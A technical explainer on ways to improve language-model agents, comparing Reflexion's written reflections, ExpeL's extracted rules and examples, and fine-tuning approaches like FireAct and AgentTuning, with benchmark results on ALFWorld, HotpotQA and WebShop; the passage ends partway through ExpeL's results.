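# Reusing past experience or practising live: Reflexion, ExpeL, FireAct and AgentTuning as ways to improve language-model agents

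## What an agent can learn from, and where the lesson is kept

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in a loop. It reads an observation (a web page, the output of a program, a description of a room), chooses an action, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. These agents search the web, write software and operate websites, but by default they learn nothing from doing so. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change. Once the text of one task drops out of the prompt, the agent starts the next task without any record of the previous one.

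*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman et al., 2023) has an agent write a short note on why an attempt failed, then retry the same task with the note in its prompt. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2024) lets an agent practise on training tasks, then gives it general rules and worked examples from that practice when it meets new tasks. Two other methods change the model itself. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu et al., 2023) records GPT-4 answering questions with a search engine and fine-tunes smaller models on its successful attempts. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2023) does much the same across six kinds of task, and mixes in ordinary chat data to try to preserve the smaller model's general abilities. Online reinforcement learning also changes the model's weights, based on the rewards the model earns on its own new attempts.

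### The agent loop, a trajectory and ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes a complete household task from ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The agent gets a description of a kitchen, including thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a sink and a dining table, and an instruction to put a clean lettuce on the table. It starts by writing two thoughts, a plan to find a lettuce, wash it and put it on the table, and a list of places where a lettuce is likely to be, with the fridge first. The simulator returns only "OK" after each thought, because thoughts change nothing in the kitchen.

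The agent then goes to the fridge, opens it, and finds a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It goes to the dining table and sees a lettuce among fifteen other things. It takes the lettuce, goes to the sink, cleans it, goes back to the table and puts it down. That makes eight actions, with five thoughts along the way.

A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, with its observations, thoughts and actions. A rollout is a single run of the agent that produces a trajectory. Zeng and colleagues store a trajectory as a conversation $(u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_n, a_n)$, where each $u$ is text from the environment and each $a$ is the model's reply, together with a final reward between 0 and 1. This format is convenient because chat models already train on conversations.

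ReAct is the prompting format behind the lettuce example. At step $t$ an ordinary agent chooses its action $a_t$ from the context so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation. ReAct also allows any piece of free text, called a thought, as an action. A thought brings back no new information from the environment, but it joins the context, so every later step can use it. The model learns the format from in-context examples, which are worked examples in the prompt that guide it without changing its weights. People wrote the lettuce trajectory by hand to serve as one of these examples.

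Yao and colleagues' best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 ALFWorld test games with PaLM-540B, a Google model. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45%, and the agent using it often lost track of what it had already done. Thoughts did not prevent all reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the failed ReAct attempts at question answering that the team sorted by hand. This category includes getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

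Researchers dispute why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld scores to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, hurt the agent's performance. It attributes none of the success to the thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with the 45% that the same examples produced without them. The point about resemblance is easier to accept, because the prompt for a cleaning task contained two solved cleaning tasks. Anyone judging a claim that an agent has learned something should therefore check which examples its prompt contained before the learning.

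### Three shared benchmarks

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a visual household simulator into a text game with six types of chore, such as heating an object or examining it under a lamp. It has 3,553 training tasks, and most agent papers use a test set of 134 tasks in rooms that don't appear in training.

Crowd workers wrote the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) from Wikipedia, and most of the questions need facts from more than one article. One asks for the earlier band of the member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. A reader must first find out that this was the singer, and who the singer was, and then look up the singer's previous band.

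*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a shop with 1.18 million real Amazon products and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size and colour, and buys one item.

New papers still use two of the three benchmarks. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses ALFWorld with a list of ten text commands, and *KGCaRe* (2026) tests on 500 HotpotQA questions.

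### Text in the prompt, or a change to the weights

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent memory into text, weights and a "latent" form that stores vectors from inside the model. None of the four methods uses the latent form. *NextMem* (2026) expresses the difference between the other two in symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $p$ for the instructions and $s$ for the current situation. If the lesson is a text $c$, the agent's output is $\text{LLM}(\theta;\, p \,\|\, s \,\|\, c)$, which is the same model with a longer input. If the lesson is in the weights, the output is $\text{LLM}(\theta + \Delta\theta;\, p \,\|\, s)$, which is an altered model with no extra input.

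Reflexion and ExpeL store experience as text. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raw trajectories, corrected or criticised versions of single trajectories, and rules drawn from many trajectories. Reflexion's notes are the second kind. ExpeL uses the first and third, putting past successes and general rules into the prompt.

Anyone who can send a prompt to a model can teach it this way. Zhao and colleagues give that as a main reason for their design, since the makers of GPT-4 and Claude sell access to the models but don't release the weights. The drawback is that every prompt must include the lesson, and prompts have a maximum length. Shinn and colleagues kept only the last one to three reflections for this reason.

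FireAct and AgentTuning use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the recorded actions. This requires a model that one is allowed to train. Both papers used Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public. FireAct also tuned GPT-3.5 through its provider's fine-tuning service, where the customer submits examples and can then call the tuned model but never receives its weights. For most of its experiments, FireAct used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves $\theta$ fixed and trains small added matrices, so only $\Delta\theta$ changes.

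Small models may need fine-tuning more than large ones. Yao and colleagues tried both prompting and fine-tuning on HotpotQA, using PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. When the models were prompted with examples, ReAct was the worst of four formats at both sizes. After fine-tuning on 3,000 correct trajectories, it was the best.

By contrast, *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) argues that changes to a model's weights often do not carry over to another model, are expensive to revise, and can damage what the model already knew. The paper proposes a text memory for chat assistants, so these drawbacks also help justify its own design. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained facts about users into a model, which did well on recent material but lost older facts and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. The paper therefore combines the two approaches, using the weights to supply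 an answer and a text store to check it. Its evidence covers only facts, and it so far only proposes extending the method to skills.

### Whose attempts, and when

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates methods in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, by how their data arises. For agents, this distinction comes down to whose rollouts the learning uses and when those rollouts happen.

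Learning is online if the learner generates its own rollouts, in its current state, as it learns. It is offline if the rollouts come from a fixed store collected before learning began, whoever made them. In off-policy learning, a well-known middle case, the store holds attempts by earlier versions of the learner and new ones keep arriving.

The distinction matters because a record shows only the results of the actions somebody took. The lettuce trajectory shows the inside of the fridge and nothing about the microwave. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, describes the simplest offline method, behaviour cloning, which assumes that an expert made the records and trains the learner to predict the recorded action in each recorded situation. Fine-tuning a language model on a teacher's successes is behaviour cloning. The method is weak in situations the expert never got into,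 such as the one after the learner's own first mistake.

Shridhar and colleagues measured the difference in 2020, with models far smaller than today's. They trained one agent on a fixed set of expert demonstrations and an identical agent interactively with DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches. Both agents saw the same number of episodes. When moved from the text game to the visual simulator, the interactive agent completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 6% and 5% for the other agent. All of these scores are low, and the interactive agent needed an expert available throughout training, which few projects have.

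The four methods do not fall neatly on either side of the line:

- Reflexion is online on both questions. The agent makes its own attempts, on the spot, at the very task that somebody wants done. Yet the weights never change, and the notes serve that one task.
- ExpeL begins online, with the agent practising on training tasks and retrying its failures in the manner of Reflexion. Then the practice stops, and the model draws its rules from the stored attempts, a step that Zhao and colleagues compare to off-policy learning. At test time the agent gets a single try at each new task.
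- FireAct and AgentTuning are offline for the student, the smaller model, which never acts during training. But the teacher acted live. Chen and colleagues needed GPT-4 to query a working Google search tool, and Zeng and colleagues needed environments in which GPT-4 could shop, do chores and run database queries.

"Offline" means that the model needs no environment while it trains, though someone must have run one earlier. The term doesn't specify where the lesson is kept. ExpeL extracts text from a fixed store of experience, and FireAct uses such a store to update the model's weights. Online reinforcement learning also updates the weights, but from live practice.

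### What decides that an attempt succeeded

Every one of these methods needs a success signal, something that marks an attempt as good or bad. The papers use five kinds:

- A reference answer. HotpotQA supplies one for each question, and the usual test is an exact match. The test is strict: in the hand-sorted ReAct failures, 29% were right answers that did not match the reference wording.
- A reward from the environment. ALFWorld reports when a task is complete, and WebShop scores the purchase.
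- A hand-written rule. ALFWorld has no way to report that an attempt has become hopeless, so Shinn and colleagues ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions.
- Tests that run the result. For programming tasks, Reflexion's agent writes up to six unit tests (small checks of a program's output) and runs its own code against them. In AgentTuning's operating-system tasks, GPT-4 wrote the task, a reference solution and the script that compared the two.
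- A model as judge, which reads the trajectory and classifies it as a success or a failure. Shinn and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld as an alternative to the rule.

Some signals carry more information than others. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues compute the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matching attributes} + \text{matching options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

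where the price term is 1 or 0, and $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score if the agent bought the wrong sort of product altogether. Suppose that the request is for black-and-blue sneakers, waterproof, with soft soles, under 90 dollars. That is two attributes, one option and a price. Sneakers that meet everything except the soft soles earn 3/4. An agent can learn from 3/4 that it was close, although the benchmark counts only a full score of 1 as a success.

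The methods use the success signal at different stages. FireAct and AgentTuning use it to discard the teacher's bad attempts before training. AgentTuning kept only trajectories with a reward of 1, except on Mind2Web, a hard web-navigation benchmark, where it accepted rewards of two thirds or more. ExpeL needs the signal during practice, to pair a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and to pick the successes worth showing again. Online reinforcement learning needs it for every rollout it trains on.

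Reflexion needs a signal of success or failure while the agent is working, because that signal determines whether the agent tries again. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues graded each attempt against the reference answer before allowing another. New questions from users don't come with reference answers, so an agent in ordinary use would have to rely on a weaker signal.

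## Retrying a task with written reflections: Reflexion

In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes notes on the failure and retries with those notes in its prompt. ExpeL later adopted this loop for its practice attempts.

### The loop

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and the self-reflection model writes the note. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models with different prompts. The evaluator is whatever supplies the success signal. One run goes like this:

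1. The actor works through the task from the start and produces a trajectory $\tau_0$.
2. The evaluator gives the trajectory a score $r_0$, often just success or failure.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a reflection $sr_0$.
4. The program adds $sr_0$ to the memory and drops the oldest note if the memory is full.
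5. The environment returns to its starting state and the actor tries again, with the notes in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

The memory held three notes for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. In programming, the actor also got its previous code and the test results.

Step 3 is the hard one because a trajectory may contain thirty actions and end in a single "fail", which doesn't show which action caused the failure. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem. Reflexion uses a language model to guess the cause, and the guess may be wrong.

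### One household task, two attempts

Shinn and colleagues show both attempts at the ALFWorld task of examining a mug with a desk lamp. The room has two desks, six drawers, six shelves and other furniture.

On the first attempt the agent plans to find a mug and then a lamp. It searches the drawers, reaches desk 1, and sees a mug and a desk lamp there. It picks up the mug, then decides to look for a lamp, starting with desk 1. Because it is already at desk 1, the simulator returns "nothing happens". The agent moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has now found one, and tries twice to use it. Neither try has any effect, and the attempt fails.

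In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its search and writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also records that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there next time.

The second attempt takes three actions. The agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

The diagnosis in that note is doubtful, because on the second attempt the agent again took the mug before the lamp and succeeded. Its real mistake on the first attempt was walking away from a lamp in plain view. The note helped by recording a fact about the room, which was still true because ALFWorld put everything back in the same place after the reset. Such a note is much less useful when the details change between attempts.

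### The 2023 results

On ALFWorld, the actor was GPT-3 with the ReAct prompts of Yao and colleagues. Shinn and colleagues allowed it up to 12 attempts at each of the usual 134 test tasks, and with reflections it solved 130. The comparison agent used the same rule for abandoning an attempt and also retried, but wrote no reflections. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and finished 22 points lower. In its failed runs, it often acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up, and reflection removed almost all of these errors. The 130 includes every task solved in any of the 12 attempts, so it is not comparable with the 71% that PaLM-540B scored with one attempt per task.

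Reflexion used 100 HotpotQA questions and let the agent retry each one until it had failed three times in a row. With GPT-4 and a Wikipedia search tool, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. With the older text-davinci-003, it rose from 30% to 55%.

In another experiment, the team gave the agent the right Wikipedia passages instead of having it search for them, so that only its reasoning could go wrong. They compared an agent that kept its last trajectory in the prompt with one that also wrote a reflection on it. The reflection added 8 points, which amounts to eight questions. This is the paper's closest test of the effect of the written reflection alone on this benchmark.

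Reflexion's best-known result is in programming. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems, and MBPP is a larger set of basic exercises. The usual measure is the share of problems for which a single submitted solution passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Reflexion's agent can't see those tests, so it checks its code against its own, revises the code when it fails, and submits once.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one draft | GPT-4 with Reflexion | Wrong solutions among those that passed the agent's own tests |
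|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% |
| Leetcode Hard, Python (40 problems) | 7.5% | 15.0% | not reported |

Reflexion did worse than plain GPT-4 only on MBPP in Python. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to the agent's own tests, which passed wrong solutions 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When the tests accept wrong code, the loop stops early and the agent submits that code.

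False passes can explain why Reflexion didn't improve on plain GPT-4, but they don't fully explain why it did worse. If weak tests accept a wrong first draft, the agent submits the same draft that plain GPT-4 would have submitted. Reflexion also improved on the Rust version of MBPP, where the rate of false passes was about the same. To fall below the baseline, the agent has to replace correct code with incorrect code. This may have happened on MBPP Python because 59% of the solutions that failed the agent's own tests were correct, the highest share of the four benchmarks with data. Shinn and colleagues expected the agent to notice a faulty test and leave correct code alone, but it probably didn't always do so.

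Reflexion also reports results with parts of the method removed, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. With reflection but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was right and kept editing it. With tests but no reflection, it stayed at 60%, and with both it rose to 68%. The pattern makes sense, but each 8-point difference is only four problems.

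Reflexion brought no gain in two experiments. On 100 WebShop requests, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent did no better with reflections than without them, and the reflections it wrote were unhelpful. They think shopping searches need more varied exploration than the agent could produce. With starchat-beta, a weaker open model, HumanEval accuracy averaged 0.26 over eight runs both with and without Reflexion. They took this to mean that only stronger models can write useful corrections.

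### Why retries need a control

Suppose that an agent solves a task 40% of the time, never learns anything, and may try four times, with some signal that tells it when to stop. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k = 1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87.$$

A chart of this agent would climb from 40% to 87% over four trials, and it would look just like learning.

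Real agents do much worse than the formula predicts, because they often fail the same task again. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, gave GPT-4o-mini six tries at each of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, with no notes. It solved 56.7% on the first try and 74.6% within six, whereas independent attempts would have reached 99%. On 100 HotpotQA questions, it went from 36% to 50% in five tries, whereas the formula predicts 89%.

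Part of the reason is that tasks differ. If an agent always solves the same 40% of its tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 40% however many times it tries. Agents also repeat the same mistakes. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs that solve large optimization problems by a prescribed method. In all ten independent attempts at one problem, about cutting stock material with little waste, Claude Sonnet 5 labelled its answer optimal without proving it.

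The baseline therefore has to be plain retrying, not the first-attempt score or the formula. The same agent should get the same success signal and the same number of tries, but write no notes. Ideally, both versions also share the first attempt, so that luck on that try doesn't favour either.

Many papers don't compare reflection with plain retries. *Aria* (2025) describes an agent that translates mathematics into formal statements which a compiler can check. On one benchmark it scored 44% with up to 16 reflection attempts per step and 14% with a single attempt, and the paper credits the difference to reflection. Some of the difference must come from having up to fifteen more attempts, but without a plain-retry comparison we can't tell how much. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) reports that Reflexion with an 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.1%,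 76.0% and 80.7% on ALFWorld after one, two and three attempts, but its table has no row for plain retries. Bai and colleagues' results with plain retries suggest that several points of that gain would have come without reflection.

Shinn and colleagues did include the control on ALFWorld and HotpotQA. They reported that their plain agents never solved a HotpotQA question they had failed the first time, even though the model's output could vary from run to run. Bai and colleagues' plain agent recovered 14 such questions. The two studies used different models, so this does not refute the 2023 result, but a baseline that never recovers is unusual enough to check.

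Bai and colleagues also ran the comparison with three newer models on WebShop and MiniWoB, which has 64 kinds of small browser task. Each agent had up to six tries, and the versions with and without notes shared the first try. The ALFWorld and HotpotQA rows are from the GPT-4o-mini runs.

| Tasks | Model | Plain retrying | With reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | 76.1% |
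| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

The newer models did better with reflection in four of six settings. The only gain clearly larger than noise was 16 points for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25), the benchmark on which Reflexion failed in 2023. GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with reflection on both benchmarks, so the effect seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the task.

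Reflection does better in other controlled tests. Cheng and colleagues ran 12 current models on 81 problems, and 119 first attempts failed. One retry with a written diagnosis solved 94 of those, while a fresh attempt solved 67. By the tenth attempt the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. Cheng and colleagues point out that the comparison is flawed because the reflecting agent also received its earlier program and the fresh one did not. Much of the early lead also came from one strict rule, which rejects programs that claim an unproven optimum. Without that rule, the lead after one retry falls from 27 problems to 8.

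*RMSWeb* (2026) collected successful web trajectories to use as training data. It retried more than 1,500 tasks that had failed in the first round for up to four more rounds. With reflections, 33.6% of the tasks reached two successes, compared with 20.9% without them. The gap widened with every round.

Methods given the same number of tries can also differ in cost. On WebShop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Bai and colleagues' reflecting agent used about 120,500 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) per request, while plain retrying used 39,100. To compare methods at equal cost, Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, fixed the budget in dollars and let each method retry until the money ran out. They found that plain step-by-step prompting with retries beat Reflexion on number puzzles, HumanEval and HotpotQA, though they expected Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval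 with a bigger budget.

### The dispute over self-correction

On HotpotQA, Reflexion used the reference answer to decide whether to retry. Huang, Chen and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that there is little reason to ask the model if one already has the answer.

One experiment tests the effect of removing the reference answer. The model answers, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again, for up to two rounds. In one version the loop stops as soon as the answer matches the reference, while in the other the model must decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

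On the same 100 HotpotQA questions, without a search tool, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% when the reference answers determined when to stop retrying. Without the reference answers, it scored 49% after one round and 43% after two. On grade-school arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the reference answers and fell to 89.0% without them. GPT-3.5 did worst on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where one round of review without the reference answers cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

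In a retry loop, a reference answer keeps the model from changing answers that are already right. Huang and colleagues found that without one, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to arithmetic problems about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one.

Feedback based on the reference answer also leaks information. One of Shinn and colleagues' examples asks which of two musicians, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, has been in more bands. The agent picks Doherty and learns that this is incorrect. On the second attempt it counts seven bands for each of them, but concludes that Craig has been in more. Since there are only two candidates, the agent can infer the correct answer from the feedback alone, without any reflection.

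The objection applies to the HotpotQA results, but much less to Reflexion's programming results, where the agent wrote its own tests, or to ALFWorld, where a hand-written rule ended an attempt. The Rust experiment is consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings, since reflection without tests made GPT-4 worse there too.

Huang and colleagues also criticised the prompts in an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-correction greatly improved the coverage, but the first prompt had never clearly said that all the concepts must appear. With that instruction added, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Anyone comparing a first attempt with a corrected one should check that both got the same instructions.

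*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this conclusion in its title. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), reached a conclusion closer to that of Huang and colleagues. It found no earlier work in which a model had corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to write. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and after large-scale fine-tuning, which belongs with training on the agent's own attempts.

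Early evidence suggested that, given a trustworthy signal, it is enough to tell the model to try again without telling it what is wrong. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on planning tasks, graph colouring and a number puzzle, using a reliable checker that told the model only that its answer was wrong, or gave it the first error, or gave it every error. In two of the three domains, more detail made the results worse. Repeating the original question until the checker accepted an answer gave comparable gains. For code, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repairing their own programs with the same models writing new ones on an equal budget. Repair did not always do better, especially when the budget was small.

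Newer results suggest the opposite, at least for feedback that identifies the fault. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, when a judge model rejected a program with a written reason, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the feedback was only that the result had missed the target, 25 of 64 succeeded. GPT-6 Luna's failures were mostly of this second kind, and within three attempts it solved 75 problems with reflection and 76 with fresh attempts. The judge's reasons were often easy to act on, for example by dropping the word "optimal" from the program, so 41 of 44 is probably close to the best success rate possible with detailed feedback.

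Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, fed seven models the error messages from the benchmarks' own tests. All of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 points on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gained 9.8 points on HumanEval, so starchat-beta's failure in 2023 does not generalize to all small models. However, the same tests guided and graded the repairs, so users without such tests should expect smaller gains. Error messages locate undefined names exactly but help much less with faulty logic, and the models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of errors where the code ran and gave the wrong result.

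Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested reflection within a single attempt, with no real success signal. Instead, a language model judged the trajectory after every action. On 250 requests involving several household devices, five of six models scored lower with reflection than with no agent loop, though the differences were within the margin of error. Compared with plain ReAct, reflection changed every model's score by about a point or less. The algorithm may have hurt performance by never resetting the judge's score after a bad verdict, which makes the agent write a new reflection after every later action, whether or not it has recovered.

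On this evidence, I would not expect a prompted model to improve its reasoning by rereading it, and I see no strong reason in the 2026 work to think agents are different. When a compiler, test suite or simulator can check the model's work, improving the content of the feedback is usually more useful.

### Signs that reflection is not working

Agents that are stuck repeat themselves. Bai and colleagues found that retries never succeeded when the agent issued exactly the same sequence of actions as in an earlier failure on the same task, across 304 such retries on ALFWorld and 157 on HotpotQA. Retries with a changed sequence succeeded 19.5% of the time on ALFWorld and 6.0% on HotpotQA. Notes normally reduce this repetition, from 37.6% of retries to 10.9% on ALFWorld, so an agent that keeps repeating itself with notes in its prompt is not using them.

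The agent can also repeat a mistake less obviously. In one WebShop task, it had to buy a foundation in a particular shade, but it chose the wrong product in the right shade and failed. On the second try, the reflecting agent opened a different product, which did not come in that shade. On all four remaining tries, it went back to the first product and bought it.

Another warning sign is a success rate that rises early and then goes flat. On ALFWorld, Bai and colleagues' reflecting agent reached 76.1% on the third attempt and solved no more tasks in the next three, while the agent without notes was still slowly catching up. Hiding the notes on a random quarter of the retries gave 81.3%, although that lead over showing them every time is within the noise. Different schedules for showing the notes also solved different tasks. Of 58 tasks that failed at first, the best single schedule recovered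 33, while 49 were recovered by at least one of the five. When progress stops, a few attempts without the notes are easy to try.

The notes are also worth reading, because vague ones are a bad sign, as on WebShop in 2023, and so are confident ones that name the wrong cause. Another of Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA examples asks for the best-known role, in the sitcom "'Allo 'Allo!", of an actor from the film "Grown-Ups". The agent first answers with the role of Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film. It succeeds on the second attempt by looking up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, although the printed reflection recommends searching for Gorden Kaye.

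When the success signal is weak, it helps to count how many right answers turn wrong between attempts, as Huang and colleagues did. If that number is close to the number of wrong answers corrected, retrying changes answers but does little to improve overall accuracy.

The most direct way to test whether an agent's notes help it is to replace them with notes from another task. If the agent does equally well, the notes are not what is helping it. In *REFLEX* (2026), a language model wrote controllers for a simulated swinging arm while a second model criticised them, using a record of how each controller had behaved. The system needed an average of 5.5 model calls to reach the target score with the correct records, 10.3 with no critic, and 14.7 when the researchers shuffled the records, so misleading records were worse than having no critic. The final scores were nearly the same in every version,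 and there were only ten runs of each.

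## Drawing rules and examples from past attempts: ExpeL

ExpeL's rules and examples are meant for tasks the agent hasn't seen, whereas Reflexion's notes help only with the task they came from. Zhao and colleagues compare ExpeL to a student who works through practice problems and then takes an exam.

ExpeL needs a success signal only during practice, so it can work where Reflexion can't, for example when an agent can't undo a purchase and try again, or when it gets no feedback on whether its answer was right.

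### The three stages

The first stage is a Reflexion loop, in which a ReAct agent running on gpt-3.5-turbo gets up to three retries at each training task. Every trajectory, successful or failed, goes into the experience pool. The reflections help the agent during practice, but the later stages don't use them.

In the second stage, GPT-4 reads the pool and writes the insights. It reads two kinds of batch. Some batches pair a failed attempt with a successful attempt at the same task. The environments are deterministic, so the difference in outcome must come from something the agent did differently. Other batches contain successes at different tasks (eight at a time for HotpotQA and ALFWorld, four for WebShop), and GPT-4 looks for good habits that they share. It works through all the pairs first and then the groups, always with the current list of rules in its prompt. For each batch it can make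 up to four changes, and at most one to any existing rule:

- ADD a rule that is very different from the existing ones and useful for other tasks.
- EDIT a rule that is too narrow or could be better.
- UPVOTE a rule that is strongly relevant to the batch.
- DOWNVOTE a rule that contradicts or duplicates another.

A new rule starts with an importance count of 2. An UPVOTE or an EDIT adds 1, a DOWNVOTE subtracts 1, and the program deletes the rule if the count reaches 0. ExpeL uses these counts because even a successful attempt can contain poor decisions, so a rule based on it may be wrong.

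In the third stage, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its prompt contains the complete list of rules and the past successes most similar to the new task, six for HotpotQA and two each for ALFWorld and WebShop. The program finds these successes by converting each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picking the stored tasks whose embeddings are closest to the new task's. They replace the hand-written examples in an ordinary ReAct prompt.

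If the agent never solves a training task, ExpeL has no successful attempt to pair with the failed ones or to add to its groups of successes. It therefore learns from failures only on tasks that the agent eventually solved, and it learns nothing from the hardest training tasks.

### One rule through several votes

The votes in this example are invented because Zhao and colleagues don't publish a vote-by-vote record. The rule is real and comes from their ALFWorld list. It advises the agent to look for an item where people normally use it, since a pan, for example, is more likely to be on a stove burner than in a cabinet.

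| Batch that GPT-4 reads | Operation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A failed search for a pan in cabinets and drawers, and a success that found it on a burner | ADD "Look for pans on the stove burners first" | 2 |
| A failed and a successful search for a knife | EDIT the rule to cover any item, with the pan as an example | 3 |
| Eight successes | DOWNVOTE, because another rule already says to check likely places first | 2 |
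| Eight more successes | DOWNVOTE, for the same reason | 1 |
| Eight more successes, two of which found an item quickly by thinking about its use | UPVOTE | 2 |

If the last operation had been another DOWNVOTE, the program would have deleted the rule, even though it was good advice.

The count records how often GPT-4 agreed with the rule while reading trajectories. The algorithm never runs the agent with and without a rule to see whether the rule helps. An EDIT counts as support even if the new wording changes the advice, and a rule that GPT-4 ignores keeps its starting count of 2. Rules added in the last few batches receive hardly any votes.

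The votes also don't reliably remove duplicates. Two of the 13 HotpotQA rules in the paper give nearly the same advice, to keep a separate record of each thing being compared. Six of the 15 WebShop rules are versions of "select the right option before buying".

### The 2023 results

Zhao and colleagues ran the experiments in July and August 2023 on 100 HotpotQA questions, 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 WebShop requests. They used four-fold validation, in which the agent practised on half of the tasks and was tested on the other half, and then the halves swapped roles. Other papers use these 134 ALFWorld tasks only for testing, so ExpeL's practice tasks were unusually close to its test tasks.

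| Agent (gpt-3.5-turbo, one attempt) | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28% | 40% |
| ExpeL, insights only | 36% | 50% |
| ExpeL, past successes only | 31% | 55% |
| ExpeL, both | 39% | 59% |

Rules helped more with HotpotQA's questions, and examples helped more with ALFWorld's household chores. According to the paper, HotpotQA needs general skill in searching and analysing, while ALFWorld needs exact sequences of actions, which are easier to copy from an example.

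Combining rules and examples gained more than the sum of their separate gains only on WebShop, although Zhao and colleagues call the two parts synergistic. On HotpotQA, rules alone added 8 points, examples alone added 3, and both together added 11. On ALFWorld, the separate gains were 10 and 15, but the combined gain was 19. On WebShop, the average reward rose from 0.665 to 0.675 with rules, to 0.67 with examples and to 0.701 with both, so the improvement was small even with both.

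The ALFWorld scores for each type of chore show what rules can't teach:

| Chore | ReAct | Insights only | Past successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 50% | 61% | 73% | 83% |
| Clean an object | 61% | 87% | 74% | 74% |
| Heat an object | 13% | 12% | 43% | 43% |
| Cool an object | 71% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 0% | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 0% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

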